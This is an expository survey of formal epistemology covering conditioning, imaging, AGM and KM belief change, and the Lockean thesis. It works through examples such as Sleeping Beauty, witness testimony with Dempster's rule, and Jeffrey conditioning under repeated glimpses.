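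Friedman and Halpern prove a general result of this kind for rankings of histories by plausibility, which need not be numerical. They show that revision and update are both conditioning applied to an initial ranking. Update corresponds to rankings that favor histories in which abnormal events happen as late as possible, so a surprising observation always gets a recent explanation. This makes it harder to see imaging as a rival to conditioning for learning about change, at least for someone who has credences about how things change. Imaging does require less, since the librarian could use it without having had any opinion at noon about whether the robot would get the order.

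Eva and colleagues accept that in epistemology there may be no deep difference between revising and updating beliefs. They apply the distinction to supposing, where they think it is still valuable.

### From credences to beliefs

Katsuno and Mendelzon described imaging as a probabilistic version of update and conditioning as a probabilistic version of revision. Many others repeated the claim, but Eva and colleagues knew of no systematic attempt to check it. AGM and KM deal only with outright beliefs, so checking the claim requires a way to get from credences to beliefs. Eva and colleagues used the Lockean thesis, which says that a person believes a proposition if and only if their credence in it is at least some threshold t, where t is above 1/2 and at most 1. They then asked which of the AGM and KM rules a person's beliefs would obey if the person changed their credences by conditioning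 or imaging and then applied the threshold.

Conditioning obeys all the AGM rules under two assumptions. First, the person's beliefs, including those under a supposition, must be *cogent*, meaning that they are logically consistent and include everything that follows from them. Second, the threshold t must be no higher than about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio. An older result by Gärdenfors covers the case where t = 1, so that belief requires certainty.

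To see why the threshold matters, suppose someone believes anything to which they give a credence of at least 0.8. Their credence is 0.3 in "book only", 0.2 in "both" and 0.5 in "magazine only", so they believe that exactly one item is on the floor (0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8). If they learn that the book is on the floor, their credence in "exactly one" falls to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and they give up the belief. This violates Preservation, because the news was consistent with everything they believed.

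With a threshold of 0.6, they would keep the belief, but their original beliefs would not be cogent. They would believe that exactly one item is on the floor (0.8) and that the magazine is on the floor (0.7), but not that only the magazine is on the floor (0.5), although this follows from the other two beliefs. Shear and Fitelson proved in 2019 that every violation of Preservation at a threshold of 0.618 or below involves some failure of cogency. With Eva, they extended the result to the two AGM rules that their earlier paper had not covered.

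Imaging satisfies all the KM rules at any threshold, as long as the person's beliefs are cogent in a language that includes Stalnaker's conditionals. Neither method fits the other's theory in this way. Conditioning can violate Compositionality at every threshold below 1, and imaging can violate Preservation at every threshold, even when the beliefs are cogent. The robot example shows how imaging can violate Preservation. The librarian starts out certain that exactly one item is on the floor, but after imaging her credence in this is 0.5, which is below any permitted threshold.

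These results support the analogy, but their assumptions are demanding. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, a person with any threshold up to 0.999 believes of each ticket that it will lose, so their beliefs are not cogent. A person with a threshold of 0.618 also believes things at odds of only about 1.6 to 1.

There are other ways to derive beliefs from credences. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) studies one that Leitgeb proposed, and notes that any such method yields a form of revision that tracks conditioning, in which one conditions the credences and then applies the method to get the new beliefs. Finding out which rules the resulting revisions obey takes more work.

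The Lockean thesis also allows people to learn something from a proposition they already believe. Suppose a person believes anything to which they give a credence of at least 0.8, and their credence that the book is on the floor is exactly 0.8. Being told that it is on the floor makes them more confident, and the change can affect their other beliefs. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) looks for a method by which news of something already believed leaves the set of beliefs unchanged. Conditioning is guaranteed to change nothing only when the credence is already 1.

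### Supposing that it is so and supposing that it were

To suppose something is to accept it temporarily to see what would follow. Eva and colleagues illustrate the difference between the indicative and subjunctive moods with an example adapted from the philosopher Ernest Adams. If we suppose that Oswald *didn't* shoot Kennedy, we conclude that someone else did, because Kennedy was certainly shot. If we suppose that Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, we conclude that Kennedy would probably have left Dallas unharmed.

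Suppose a person gives probability 0.95 to Oswald having shot Kennedy, 0.049 to someone else having done it, and 0.001 to nobody having shot him. Conditioning on "Oswald didn't shoot him" rules out the first possibility and raises the probability of another gunman to 0.049/0.05, or 0.98. Imaging instead moves the 0.95 to the nearest world where Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, which is presumably one where he fired and missed and there was no second gunman. The probability that nobody shot Kennedy therefore rises to 0.951.

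The same difference arises without a robot, when we only suppose something about the book. If the book *is* on the floor, the magazine is on the table, but if the book *were* on the floor, the magazine would still be wherever it is now. Eva and colleagues describe the second kind of supposition as asking what to believe if a "local miracle" or an ideal intervention had made the proposition true. They admit that the grammatical moods don't match the two kinds of supposing perfectly, though they come close enough for most purposes.

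#### Why causal decision theory uses imaging

A person choosing what to do has to suppose each option in turn, and decision theorists disagree about which kind of supposition to use. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by the outcomes one should expect given that one performs it, so it uses conditioning. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would cause, so it uses subjunctive supposition, for which imaging is the standard model.

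The difference matters when an act is a symptom of something it does not cause. Imagine an illness that makes people want to nap in the afternoon, although napping does no harm. Someone has these credences about themselves:

| | Naps | Doesn't nap |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Well | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The person's credence in being ill is 0.2, rising to 0.5 conditional on napping and falling to about 0.06 conditional on staying awake. If a nap adds 1 unit of value and the illness subtracts 10, evidential decision theory gives napping a value of 1 − 5 = −4 and staying awake a value of about −0.6, so it recommends staying awake. But staying awake would not prevent the illness. If the person's health is the same in the nearest world where they make the other choice, imaging leaves the credence in illness at 0.2 for both options. Napping then has a value of 1 − 2 = −1 and staying awake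 −2, so the person should nap.

Evidential decision theorists can reply that the person already knows how sleepy they feel. If the illness affects napping only by making people sleepy, the person learns nothing more about their health from deciding to nap, so conditioning on that decision also leaves their credence that they are ill unchanged. This reply works only if people have good knowledge of whatever inclines them to act.

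### An experiment on learning and supposing

Under conditioning, the credence in C after learning A should equal the earlier credence in C on the supposition that A is true. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, tested whether people's judgments follow this pattern. They recruited 40 Princeton undergraduates and used five decks of 20 cards. Each card showed a dog or a duck on one half and a green or yellow square on the other. The participants saw each card for about half a second, too briefly to keep count, then shuffled the deck and drew a card face down.

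Twenty participants then saw one half of the card, for example a green square, and estimated the probability that the other half showed a dog. The other 20 saw neither half and estimated the probability of a dog *supposing* that a green square appeared. The researchers paired each person in the second group with one in the first and asked both about the same combinations.

Learners and supposers gave almost the same average estimate, 0.50 and 0.49, but the learners were more accurate. Their estimates differed from the true proportions in the deck by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.16 for the supposers, and the learner was closer in 16 of the 20 pairs. Another 40 students did the same task with decks in which color and animal were more closely related. The average error was 0.13 for learners and 0.21 for supposers, and the learner was again closer in 16 pairs.

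A third experiment, with 60 students, was about the 1992 US presidential election. One group learned that Bill Clinton had won or lost a particular state and estimated the probability that he had the same result in another state. A second group only supposed the first result, and a third estimated the probability of the second result without learning or supposing the first. The average estimates were 0.64 for learners, 0.53 for supposers and 0.51 for the third group.

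So the first result had almost no effect when people only supposed it, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to imagine how they would respond to evidence they don't have. On the election questions, the supposers' answers are also roughly what imaging would give if the nearest world where Clinton won one state had the same results everywhere else. Imaging is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the questions were in the indicative and the card results don't fit. In the second experiment, imaging that left the other half of the card unchanged would have given answers close to 0.5, and someone who always answered 0.5 would have been wrong by about 0.3 on average. The supposers' average error was smaller, so they seem to have used the supposition to some extent.

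The experiments test how people reason, not how they should reason. They also don't test imaging directly, since nobody had to judge what the card *would* show if its other half were green. But they suggest that people's answers to "what if?" questions are a poor guide to what they will think when they get the evidence.

### Sleeping Beauty

In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, which Adam Elga brought to other philosophers' attention in 2000, it isn't clear whether the news concerns a change or a fact. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, a little later, tell her that it is Monday. If the coin landed heads, she then sleeps until the end of the week. If it landed tails, they also wake her on Tuesday, after giving her a drug that makes the two awakenings indistinguishable to her. She knows all this in advance. What should her credence in heads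 be when she wakes, and what should it be once she knows that it is Monday?

Lewis answered that her probability for heads should be 1/2 when she wakes, because she has learned nothing relevant to the coin. She can't tell the two tails awakenings apart, so each gets 1/4. Cozic, in *Imaging and Sleeping Beauty*, compares what happens next under the two rules, assuming that the Monday possibility nearest to "tails and Tuesday" is "tails and Monday".

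| Possibility | On waking | Told it is Monday, by conditioning | Told it is Monday, by imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Lewis conditioned and accepted the answer 2/3. Elga found this hard to believe, because the experimenters could just as well wait until Monday night to toss the coin. Sleeping Beauty would then have a credence of 2/3 that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land heads. Elga thought her credence on Monday must be 1/2, and reasoned backwards by conditioning that her credence in each possibility when she wakes must be 1/3.

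Imaging lets her answer 1/2 both times, which Cozic sees as a way to reconcile Lewis with Elga. But imaging alone doesn't determine her first answer. If she wakes with a credence of 1/3 in each possibility, imaging on "it is Monday" leaves her credence in heads at 1/3.

Cozic's argument for imaging draws on a 2002 result by Bernard Walliser and Denis Zwirn. They derived rules like conditioning from a probabilistic version of the AGM postulates, and rules like imaging from one of the KM postulates. If the news that it is Monday calls for an update in the KM sense, then Sleeping Beauty should use imaging.

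Conditioning does have trouble with the passage of time, because it can never remove a certainty, and on Sunday she is certain that it is Sunday. General imaging can remove it. It moves the probability of "heads, Sunday" to "heads, Monday" and divides that of "tails, Sunday" equally between the two tails awakenings, which gives the 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in the table. The change from Sunday to her awakening therefore looks like a case for update.

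But the later news doesn't report another change. When the experimenters tell her that it is Monday, it has been Monday since she woke up. She learns where she already is in time, much as the librarian learned from her glance where the book already was. Cozic raises this objection himself and agrees that the argument fails if the news calls for revision.

He replies with an example in which an observer learns about a past change in two stages. A basket may contain an apple, a banana and a coconut. The observer gives 1/4 to each of four possibilities: apple and banana, apple and coconut, apple alone, and banana and coconut. Someone then takes out any banana and any coconut. The observer first hears only that there is no longer a banana, and revises by imaging. The credences become 1/4 for apple and coconut, 1/2 for apple alone and 1/4 for coconut alone. Later the observer hears that there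 is no longer a coconut either.

Conditioning on the second message would make the observer certain that there is an apple. Imaging gives the apple a credence of 3/4, which is clearly better, since removing a coconut can't add an apple. Like the news that it is Monday, the second message narrows down an earlier one and arrives after the change has happened. Cozic concludes that the news about Monday also calls for an update.

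But the second message about the basket reports the removal of the coconut, which the first left out. Imaging accounts for what that removal would have done in each possible basket. No comparable event took Sleeping Beauty from Tuesday back to Monday. If she images when she wakes and conditions when she hears what day it is, she ends up with Lewis's 2/3 and still has to explain why she should be so confident about a fair coin that may not have been tossed yet.

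## Two witnesses, and one witness who repeats himself

In the examples so far, someone learns a bare fact, such as that the cat is indoors or the book is on the floor. People usually get such facts from someone else, and they often want a second opinion. Suppose a van crossed a junction, and an insurance assessor has a credence of 0.5 that the light was red. Omar, a bystander, tells her it was red. Later Nora, who was standing across the road, tells her the same.

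If the assessor learns from Omar that the light was red, conditioning and imaging both raise her credence in that proposition to 1. When Nora then tells her the same thing, her credence doesn't change. This is the central objection to both rules as accounts of accumulating evidence, since two independent witnesses are better than one. The problem would be worse if Nora said that the light was green. The assessor could not condition on that, because her credence in it would be 0, and imaging would make her certain that Omar was wrong.

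### What the assessor learns

The standard reply is that she learned that each witness said the light was red, not that it was red. That Omar said so and that Nora said so are different propositions, as with the two newspapers that reported the Yankees' win, so idempotence doesn't stop the second from changing her probabilities.

Suppose that each witness is right 80% of the time, whatever the color of the light. Suppose also that the reports are conditionally independent, which means that once the color is fixed, what one witness says is unrelated to what the other says. Before she hears from anyone, the assessor has these credences:

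| What they say | Light red | Light green |
|---|---|---|
| Both say red | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Only Omar says red | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Only Nora says red | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Both say green | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Omar's report rules out the last two rows. Of the remaining probability of 0.5, 0.4 is in the red column, so the assessor's credence in red rises to 0.8. Nora's report leaves only the top row, and the credence rises to 0.32/0.34, or 0.941. If Nora had said green, only the second row would have remained, and the credence would have returned to 0.5.

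In the odds form, each report has a Bayes factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds of red go from 1 to 4 to 16, and a third independent witness would take them to 64, a credence of 0.985. Conditional independence is what allows the factors to be multiplied:

P(both say red | red) = P(Omar says red | red) × P(Nora says red | red)

The same must hold given that the light was green. *Parallel evidence schemes*, a guide, explains that forensic scientists multiply in this way when two separate items each link a suspect to an activity. The reports are still related while the color is unknown. Omar's report raises the probability that Nora will say red from 0.5 to 0.68, because it makes a red light more likely.

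Nora's report has the same Bayes factor as Omar's, but it raises the credence by only 0.141, while his raises it by 0.3. Whether her report adds as much as his depends on how strength is measured. Nair (2021), in *"Adding Up" Reasons*, asks when two equally strong reasons combine into one that is twice as strong. On one proposal, the strength of a reason for belief is the logarithm of its Bayes factor, so the strengths of conditionally independent reasons add up. By that measure, Nora's report adds exactly as much as Omar's. *Nair on adding up reasons* replies that the ordinary idea of evidential support is too vague to single out one correct measure.

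Agreement between witnesses is no evidence for what they report if they are no better than chance. Each report then has a Bayes factor of 1, and so do a hundred of them together. *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (Poston 2021) discusses proofs by Michael Huemer, Erik Olsson, and Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann that, under certain probabilistic conditions, the coherence of reports cannot make their content more probable.

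### Omar says it again

Now suppose there is no Nora, and Omar repeats his statement. "Omar says it a second time" is also a new proposition, so idempotence doesn't prevent it from counting either. Its effect depends on how likely he was to repeat himself if the light was red and if it was green. If he was certain to do so either way, the Bayes factor is 1/1 and the credence stays at 0.8. The same is true if he had a 70% chance of repeating himself either way.

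When Omar merely repeats himself, his first statement *screens off* the repetition from the color of the light. B screens off C from A if P(A | B and C) = P(A | B). Once the assessor knows what Omar said first, hearing it again gives her no further information about the color.

A repetition can provide some evidence if a mistaken witness is more likely than a correct one to back down. Suppose that under oath Omar would repeat his statement with probability 0.95 if he was right and 0.7 if he was wrong. If he repeats it, the Bayes factor is about 1.36, and the credence rises from 0.8 to 0.844. If he withdraws it, the factor is 0.05/0.3, or 1/6, and the credence falls to 0.4.

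### Witnesses who share their evidence

Nora may have overheard Omar. Suppose she copied him with probability 0.5 and otherwise relied on her own eyes. Then, once Omar has said red, she says red with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the light was red and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it was green, so the Bayes factor for her report is only 1.5.

| Probability that Nora copied | Says red if red | Says red if green | Bayes factor | Credence in red |
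|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.941 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.4 | 2.13 | 0.895 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.857 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.19 | 0.826 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Even a 0.25 chance of copying nearly halves the Bayes factor, mainly because it doubles the probability that Nora says red when the light was green.

An assessor who multiplies the odds by 4 when the right factor is 1.5 is double counting. Nora's report partly repeats Omar's observation, which the assessor has already used, so she ends up with a probability of 0.941 instead of 0.857.

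Witnesses can also depend on each other without having met. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, imagine two friends, Alex and Jessie, who both predict a storm from weather forecasts that are right 80% of the time. Alex's prediction raises the credence in a storm from 50% to 68%. Jessie's then raises it to 82% if the friends saw separate forecasts, but only to 76% if they saw the same one.

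These figures imply that each friend passes on the forecast correctly 80% of the time. If they saw the same forecast, Jessie's prediction raises the credence that it predicted a storm from 80% to 94%, but doesn't make the forecast itself more reliable. However many friends repeat one forecast, the credence in a storm can never exceed 80%, whereas with separate forecasts it could get arbitrarily close to 100%.

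Pilditch and colleagues distinguish between sources sharing evidence, conferring, and having similar backgrounds, such as the same training. All three can produce the same pattern of agreement, but how much the agreement is worth depends on which one produced it. People tend to miss the redundancy when sources share evidence, though they seem to judge the effect of shared backgrounds better.

Dependence between witnesses can also strengthen a case. Suppose Nora dislikes Omar and contradicts him whenever she plausibly can. Once he has said red, she agrees with probability 0.7 if the light was red, but only 0.05 if it was green. Her agreement then has a Bayes factor of 14 and raises the credence in red to 0.982, higher than an independent witness's agreement would raise it. Similarly, when the reliability of instruments is unknown, repeated results from one can sometimes confirm more than single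 results from several.

#### Hearing it from Danny

Hearsay is harder to handle. In another example from Pilditch and colleagues, Alex and Jessie talk to Danny, and we hear only from Danny. He predicts a storm 70% of the time if both friends predict one, 50% if they disagree, and 30% if neither does. His prediction raises the credence in a storm to about 57%, whether the friends saw one forecast or two.

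The difference between separate and shared forecasts disappears in Pilditch and colleagues' example because each friend who predicts a storm makes Danny 20 percentage points more likely to predict one, whatever the other friend says. They attribute it to using the same figures for Danny in both cases, but that can't be the whole explanation. If Danny predicted a storm exactly when both friends did, his figures would still be the same in both cases, yet his prediction would make a storm 82% likely with separate forecasts and 76% likely with a shared one, just as the two friends' predictions do.

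Their more general point still holds after this correction. The figures describe how Danny *does* respond to his friends, so we can't use a model that takes them as given to work out how he *ought* to respond to friends who may have seen the same forecast. We usually know even less about the people who informed our own informants.

### How much must go into the evidence?

The standard reply works well for Omar and Nora because we can easily say what the assessor learned. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, doubts that the reply works as well in general.

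In his main example, two people each toss a coin, and someone learns that at least one coin landed heads. If they learn it from a sign announcing that it isn't the case that neither did, their credence that both landed heads should be 1/3. If they see one of the coins land heads and can't tell whose it is, their credence should be 1/2. Finally, suppose that they see a coin lying heads up, a curtain closes and reopens, and they again see a coin lying heads up, which may or may not be the same one. If they think it equally likely that they saw one coin twice or both coins once, their credence in two heads should be

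1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4

Conditioning on "at least one coin landed heads" gives 1/3 in every case. A defender of conditioning will say that the person also learned everything about how the coins looked and how long the curtain was closed. Yablo concedes that nothing is definitively wrong with this reply, but he thinks propositions describing all this would be "bafflingly complex", and that nobody could say in advance how probable two heads would be given one of them. His alternative, active conditioning, starts from the person's credences about which facts the observation might have presented to them and averages over these possibilities, as in the calculation above.

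Yablo's 3/4 is right only if the person, after seeing heads twice, thinks it equally likely that they looked at the same coin or at different coins. Suppose instead that they held this even split before looking. Two looks at one coin both show heads with probability 1/2, but looks at different coins do so with probability only 1/4. Seeing heads twice should therefore raise their credence that it was the same coin to 2/3, and their credence in two heads should be 2/3 as well. Ordinary conditioning makes this adjustment automatically, provided the person can say how likely the two sightings were on each hypothesis.

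### Imaging on the reports

The assessor could also image on what the witnesses say. The results here are calculated directly from Lewis's definition and the credences in the table of reports.

Suppose first that the nearest world in which Omar says red differs only in what he says, with the light's color and Nora's report unchanged. Within each column, imaging on his report then moves the probability of "only Nora says red" to "both say red", and the probability of "both say green" to "only Omar says red".

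| What they say | Light red | Light green |
|---|---|---|
| Both say red | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Only Omar says red | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each column still adds up to 0.5. Imaging next on Nora's report leaves 0.5 in each column of the top row, so the two witnesses' reports have not changed the assessor's probabilities about the light.

Under imaging, even a thousand witnesses would leave the probability of red at 0.5, however reliable they were. As in the example of the gardener's frost, imaging can't change the credence in a hypothesis if probability only moves between worlds that agree about it.

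This answer would be sensible if someone had paid Omar to say red whatever he saw, because his saying it would then be no evidence about the light. An assessor who knew about the payment could reach the same answer by conditioning, since Omar would be equally likely to say red whether or not the light was red.

Smets (1991), in *About Updating*, notes that most criticism of imaging targets the idea of closeness between worlds, and the result here depends on which world counts as closest. Suppose the nearest world instead keeps fixed whether each witness is *right*. If Omar correctly says green, the light is red in the nearest world where he says red. If he wrongly says green, he is still wrong in the nearest world where he says red, so the light there is green. After imaging on his report, the probability of red equals the probability that he is right, which is 0.8.

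That matches conditioning, but only because the assessor started at 0.5. If her credence in red had been 0.1, conditioning on Omar's report would have given 0.308, whereas imaging would still have given 0.8, because its result here doesn't depend on her earlier opinion about the light.

Imaging on Nora's report then sets the probability of red to the probability that *she* is right, which is also 0.8, so her agreement with Omar does not raise it. Imaging also lowers the assessor's credence that Omar said red from 1 to 0.68, much as the news about Ben's key undid the news about Ann's.

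General imaging can give 0.941 after both reports, but only if the assessor, when she images on Nora's report, moves 16/17 of the shifted probability to worlds where the light is red. Since 16/17 is 0.941 to three decimal places, she would need to know the answer before choosing the fractions.

### Dempster's rule and the cautious rule

Conditioning and imaging both revise a person's earlier credences. The theory of belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed, can instead combine two bodies of evidence without starting from a prior credence that the light was red. Suppose Omar's testimony supports red to degree 0.8. The other 0.2 is uncommitted, and is not a credence in green, since he has given no reason to believe the light was green. One can think of it as the chance that his testimony is worthless.

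If Nora's testimony also gives support of 0.8, Dempster's rule multiplies the two uncommitted parts, 0.2 × 0.2, which leaves 0.04 uncommitted. The combined support for red is 0.96, the chance that at least one of the two testimonies is good. This figure is not quite comparable with the 0.941 from conditioning, because conditioning leaves a credence of 0.059 in green, while Dempster's rule gives green zero support.

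Dempster's rule is not idempotent. If the assessor applied it each time Omar repeated himself, support would rise from 0.8 to 0.96 and then to 0.992, so he could make her nearly certain by repetition alone. This would misuse the rule, which requires distinct items of evidence. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions Induced by Non Distinct Bodies*, explains that "no elementary item of evidence should be counted twice". He adds that how two experts' opinions overlap is often almost impossible to describe.

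Denœux's cautious rule is designed for such cases. When both bodies of evidence support the same single proposition, it keeps the smaller of the two uncommitted parts instead of multiplying them. Here both parts are 0.2, so support stays at 0.8. (For more complicated evidence, the rule compares the two weights for each proposition and keeps the smaller.) The rule is idempotent, so Omar adds no support by repeating himself, but Nora adds none either, even if she is independent.

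In this simple case, the cautious rule amounts to keeping the strongest testimony and ignoring the rest. A rule from argumentation theory does the same, and some authors recommend it for independent witnesses. Pilditch and colleagues criticize it because it gives one witness the same weight as that witness backed by thousands of others who are only slightly less reliable.

When two witnesses' evidence partly overlaps, the correct support lies between the values given by Dempster's rule and the cautious rule. Suppose each witness's own sighting at the junction gives support of 0.6, and both later watched the same dashcam clip, which gives 0.5. Each witness's combined evidence leaves 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 uncommitted, so each again provides support of 0.8. Counting both sightings and the clip once leaves 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 uncommitted, for a support of 0.92. Dempster's rule gives 0.96 because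 it counts the clip twice. The cautious rule gives 0.8 because it counts the clip once but also treats the two sightings as one.

| Where the two testimonies come from | Each item counted once | Dempster's rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar, twice | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.8 |
| Two witnesses who watched the same clip | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.8 |
| Two independent witnesses | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.8 |

Each testimony has support 0.8 in every row, but the right answer differs from row to row, so no rule that uses only those two numbers can be right in all three cases. An idempotent rule is correct when the second testimony repeats the same evidence, but not when it adds distinct evidence.

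Conditioning on a proposition is the special case of Dempster's rule in which the new evidence fully supports the proposition and leaves no belief uncommitted. Combining two pieces of evidence for the same proposition multiplies their uncommitted portions. Since 0 × 0 = 0, conditioning is idempotent, meaning that repeating it changes nothing. Whether the evidence is distinct therefore matters only when it falls short of certainty.

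Destercke and Dubois (2011), in *Idempotent Conjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, write that people usually ask for idempotence when the dependence between sources is poorly known. The assessor would then stay at 0.8 until she finds out whether Nora overheard Omar. That is safe if copying is her only worry, but it ignores Nora's testimony even if Nora saw the light herself. If the assessor can estimate the chance that Nora copied, she can condition on both reports and get a probability between 0.8 and 0.941.

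## A ball seen nine times in dim light

The insurance assessor could put what she had learned into words, namely that Omar said the light was red. People often can't do this with what they see and hear for themselves, such as the cloth by candlelight. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey borrows another example from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. Someone about to play a record of Shakespeare knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and has a credence of about 0.5 in each. As soon as they hear the voice, their credence in Gielgud rises to about 0.9.

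Something definite in the sound justified the change, but the listener can't describe it and wouldn't recognize a description if someone else wrote one. The only relevant proposition the listener can easily state is that the reader is Gielgud, and they aren't certain of that.

### Jeffrey's rule

Jeffrey's rule takes the shifted credence as its starting point. If an experience changes the credence in A to q, and affects other credences only through A, then for every proposition C

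P_new(C) = q × P_old(C | A) + (1 − q) × P_old(C | not-A)

Suppose a visitor to a dim shed has a credence of 0.3 that the ball on the floor is blue. Her credence that it belongs to a girl called Ida is 0.8 if it is blue and 0.2 if it isn't, or 0.38 overall. A glimpse raises her credence in blue to 0.4. Her credence that the ball is Ida's should then be 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. For a partition with more than two members, the formula has one term for each member. When the new credence in one member is 1, the formula becomes ordinary conditioning.

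The rule gives the right answer exactly when rigidity holds for both A and not-A, meaning that the credences conditional on each stay the same. A glimpse of color shouldn't change the visitor's opinion about who owns blue balls. If she had also glimpsed a name written on the ball, that opinion might have changed, and the rule would then have failed. She could always restore rigidity by making every possible world its own member of the partition, but she would then have to choose a new credence for each world directly, which Jeffrey calls starting over from scratch.

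If the visitor looks again and her credence in blue is again 0.4 afterwards, none of her credences change. P_old(A) is already q, so the right-hand side of the formula equals her old credence in C. In this sense Jeffrey's rule is idempotent. But we still don't know whether the second look *should* have left her credence in blue at 0.4.

Jeffrey conditioning alone can't settle this. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* points out that the rule follows from the laws of probability once q and rigidity are given, so it places no limits on how an experience may change q. Someone who stares at tea leaves and comes away expecting a stock market crash can still follow the rule perfectly.

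### Field's number for each experience

A person's final credence reflects everything she believed beforehand as well as the new experience, so we can't fill this gap in the simplest way, by attaching a final credence to each kind of experience. Rudolf Carnap made this point in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s, as Wagner recounts in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*. Under such a rule, a glimpse of this kind might always leave "the ball is blue" at 0.4. But if the visitor had started at 0.9 because Ida told her that the ball was blue, a bluish glimpse should hardly bring her down that far.

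Hartry Field proposed in 1978 to separate the two contributions. He attached to each experience a number α, which he took to measure the direct effect of the sensory stimulus. For a proposition A and its negation, his version of the rule is

P_new(A) = e^α × P_old(A) / [e^α × P_old(A) + e^−α × P_old(not-A)]

Dividing this by the corresponding formula for not-A shows that the experience multiplies the odds of A by e^(2α), whatever they were before. A positive α favors A and a negative one counts against it. The credences conditional on A and on not-A stay the same, so this is still Jeffrey's rule, with q now calculated from α and the old credence in A.

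The glimpse raised the visitor's odds of blue from 3/7 to 2/3, a factor of 14/9, so α is about 0.22. The same glimpse would raise the odds from 9 to 14 for a visitor who started with a credence of 0.9, giving a new credence of 0.933.

Under Field's proposal, a look with number α followed by one with number β has the same effect as a single look with number α + β, and the order makes no difference. Petersen (2008), in *Comments on Carl Wagner's Jeffrey Conditioning and External Bayesianity*, notes that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and their colleagues at Bletchley Park measured evidence in much the same way during the Second World War, using the logarithm of the factor.

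### Garber's objection

If experiences add up, so do repetitions of the same experience. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that a person could then become almost certain of something just by having the same uncertain experience over and over.

Suppose the visitor glances at the ball nine times, from the same distance and in the same light, and each glance is just like the first. If each glance multiplies her odds on blue by 14/9, her credence in blue rises from 0.3 to 0.4, then to 0.509, 0.617, 0.715, 0.796, 0.859, 0.904, 0.936 and 0.958. After the first glance she thinks the ball is probably not blue, and after the ninth she is nearly sure that it is.

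The arithmetic would be fine for nine independent witnesses. But Field's number depends only on the type of experience, so it is the same for the first look and the ninth.

#### The looks share a source of error

One reply is that the visitor's glances are not independent evidence, because the same poor light affects them all. We can work out what this implies if we allow ourselves to describe the glimpses. Suppose that in this light a blue ball would look bluish with probability 5/6, and a ball of another color would look bluish with probability 5/12. The ball's appearance stays the same as long as the light does. Each glance registers this appearance correctly 80% of the time, and the errors of different glances are independent.

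A bluish glimpse then has probability 5/6 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.2 = 0.7 if the ball is blue, and 5/12 × 0.8 + 7/12 × 0.2 = 0.45 if it isn't. The Bayes factor is 14/9, as before. But further glances mostly help the visitor find out how the ball appears in this light. Even certainty that it appears bluish would only double the odds of blue, to 6/7, a credence of about 0.462.

| Bluish glimpses so far | Credence in blue if each has the factor 14/9 | Credence in blue if all share the same light |
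|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.509 | 0.444 |
| 3 | 0.617 | 0.457 |
| 4 | 0.715 | 0.460 |
| 9 | 0.958 | 0.462 |

A second look still adds some evidence, because the observer might have registered the ball's appearance wrongly the first time. The Bayes factor is about 1.2 for the second look and about 1.05 for the third.

#### The number depends on earlier looks

Another reply is to let the factor depend on what the person has already seen. Petersen quotes a 2002 paper in which Wagner says that "we learn nothing new from repeated glances", so every factor after the first is 1. The same idea applies in the shared light, where the later factors are slightly above 1. Wagner keeps Field's mathematics but drops the claim that the factor measures a stimulus. Instead, it represents what a person *learns* from an experience, and a person can learn different amounts from two indistinguishable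 experiences.

This answers Garber, but it gives up much of what Field wanted, since we can no longer determine the factor from the experience alone. We first have to know how much the person should learn, which was the original question.

An example from Frank Döring makes this separation of learning from experience look odd. One person is fairly sure that a shirt is blue and another is fairly sure that it isn't. Both glimpse it under a neon light, where it looks the same bluish green to each. The first person's credence in blue should fall and the second's should rise. Their odds change by different factors, so on Wagner's account they haven't learned the same thing. Petersen thinks that in one sense this seems clearly wrong.

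A finer partition removes much of the oddity. Suppose the shirt would look this way with probability 0.2 if it were blue, 0.6 if it were turquoise and 0.1 if it were green. Someone who starts with 0.8 for blue and 0.2 for turquoise will drop to 0.57 for blue, and someone who starts with 0.1 for blue and 0.9 for green will rise to 0.18. Both people use the same three probabilities for how the shirt would look, so seeing it changes their odds of blue against green, or of blue against turquoise, by the same factors. Their odds of "blue" against "not blue" change by different factors only because "not blue" means turquoise to one of them and green to the other.

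#### Is conditioning the wrong tool?

Garber went further and suspected that conditioning, even in Jeffrey's form, may be the wrong tool for describing how people learn from their senses. The calculation for the shared light is some evidence against this, since ordinary conditioning produced the whole right-hand column of the table. But we had to assume that the visitor could recognize a glimpse as bluish and say how probable it was, which Jeffrey said people often can't do.

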